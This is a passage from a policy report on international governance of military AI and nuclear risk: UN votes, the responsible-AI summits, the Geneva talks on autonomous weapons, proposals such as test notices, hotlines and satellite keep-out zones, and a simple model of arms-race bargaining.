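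The American position changed between administrations. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025 because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States also joined the opponents of the autonomous weapons resolution that year. Only Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the first such resolution in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). China abstained every year from 2023 to 2025.

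The resolution on military AI led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026). On December 4, 2026, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

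### The summits on responsible military AI

UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* explains that before 2024, governments discussed military AI mainly outside the General Assembly. The most prominent discussions were the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call for responsible use. About as many endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text, and neither China nor the United States did.

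The summits may have helped officials learn how other militaries test their systems. But the summit texts are weak as limits because they set no thresholds that a state could clearly exceed and include no procedure for handling complaints.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members. Members can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but any member can block a decision. They adopted the most recent protocol in 2003.

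Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and have a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested a softer version, with 15 days of talks a year and a draft protocol by 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine abstained.

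On November 21, 2026, members of the Convention told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it would be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

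The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997, and agree on strict rules without an American or Russian veto. But the treaty wouldn't bind the countries whose drones are most likely to meet in a nuclear crisis. A rule that a person must be able to stop an attack would interrupt a fight like the one in the strait only if both navies followed it.

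### Proposals for reducing the risk of nuclear war

Some proposals ask less of rivals than a cap on their forces, and several have Cold War precedents.

One possible limit is to exempt nuclear command systems and warning satellites from attack. This would make a conventional war less likely to turn nuclear through entanglement. Other countries might not recognize a single breach, because satellites also fail on their own. Suppose a country has six warning satellites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. One will fail about twice a year, but two will fail on the same day only about once in 180 years, unless something such as a solar storm affects them all. A second loss on the same day would be strong evidence of an attack, but it might come too late to calm a crisis.

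In 2021, Acton and two colleagues proposed keep-out zones around satellites in high orbits. The zones would give earlier warning of an attack, because trackers could see a spacecraft enter one before it did any harm, but they wouldn't stop cyberattacks or lasers fired from the ground. Intrusions into command networks are a harder problem, since spying and preparing an attack can look the same.

The bigger obstacle is that China would want something in return for sparing satellites that help the United States intercept Chinese conventional missiles. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make the exemption easier to accept. But in 2024 a former commander of American nuclear forces hoped that AI would allow "more effective integration" of the two, according to the Arms Control Association.

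Advance notice of tests makes it less likely that a state will mistake a test for an attack. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, and China and Russia have had their own agreement since 2009. Governments could extend such notices to hypersonic gliders of all ranges and to missile-defence tests. Warning satellites would spot most unannounced launches. Notices must also reach the crews who operate warning radars. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

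Crisis communication links would help leaders explain accidents before fear builds on both sides. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about unidentified objects on their warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could lead to nuclear war. A similar agreement about AI failures would be useful for the drone boats in the strait. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) mentions a September proposal for a US-Chinese alert system covering AI problems that threaten national security.

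If states agree to answer each other's calls and explain their actions in a crisis, ignoring a call is an obvious breach, but a false explanation is hard to detect. Ignored calls are still a problem. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Indian and Pakistani officers, by contrast, used their military hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

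Shared technical standards could reduce false alarms and misplaced trust in software. Rivals might agree on some of the safeguards for human control described earlier, such as regular tests of whether officers catch false alarms. Outsiders would probably never notice a breach, but that matters less than it would with a cap on weapons, because a state benefits from making its own warning system reliable even if its rival cheats. A government in a hurry could still skip the tests.

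Such standards could start outside a treaty. According to ABC News, the UN's disarmament research institute set up a centre on AI and security in 2026 with money from all five of the major nuclear powers, and is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies. The five governments are funding this work although they could not agree on the resolution about nuclear command.

### Does it help if rivals are evenly matched?

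In Hatz's review, the historical comparison suggests that rivals accept limits more readily when neither is clearly ahead, but the model of technology races suggests that a close race is especially dangerous. Both can be right, as a simple example shows.

Suppose two states can race for a lasting lead in military AI, which is worth 100 to the winner, and racing costs each side 5. A freeze gives each side 50. If both think they have an even chance of winning, racing is worth 45 to each and they should prefer the freeze. If both think they have a 60 percent chance, racing looks worth 55 and both refuse the freeze. They can't both be right, but each keeps its best software secret, so neither can easily correct the other.

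A clear lead causes a different problem. If both sides agree that one has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 75 to the leader and 15 to the other side. The leader would rather race than accept an equal freeze. Both sides would do better under an agreement that split the benefits 80 to 20, but few governments would sign a treaty that made them the permanent loser, which is roughly how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

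Bargaining among three rivals is harder still, and Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear "peers". The nuclear balance matters much less for limits on behaviour and information. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but they limited their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of launchers. Perry World House thinks nuclear uses of AI may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear issues. That seems plausible for crisis links and shared standards, but much less so for caps on AI capabilities.

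### Limiting effects instead of technologies

Favaro and colleagues suggested that governments limit dangerous effects instead of regulating each technology separately. A ban on anti-satellite missiles would still let states disable a warning satellite by laser, jamming or hacking, while a ban on disabling warning satellites would cover any method, including ones not yet invented. Limiting effects would also mean that diplomats wouldn't have to define AI.

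Disputes over space weapons support this argument. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a resolution, based on a Russian and Chinese approach, against being the first to place weapons in orbit. The United States, which plans to put interceptors in orbit, voted against it. Even its supporters would have trouble enforcing it, because a satellite that can grab and repair another satellite can also wreck it.

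But a limit on effects lets states keep the weapons. If a state promises not to blind its rival's satellites but keeps lasers that could do it, the rival still has to plan for them and may still build more missiles. The promise would also be hardest to keep in a war, when breaking it could bring a large military advantage. Limits on effects are therefore better suited to crisis stability than to arms-race stability.

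The 1995 ban on blinding lasers combines the two approaches by prohibiting lasers only when they are designed to blind people. It worked partly because armies could do without such weapons. A ban on lasers designed to blind warning satellites would be harder to enforce, because a laser built to dazzle a spy satellite's camera might also work against a warning sensor.
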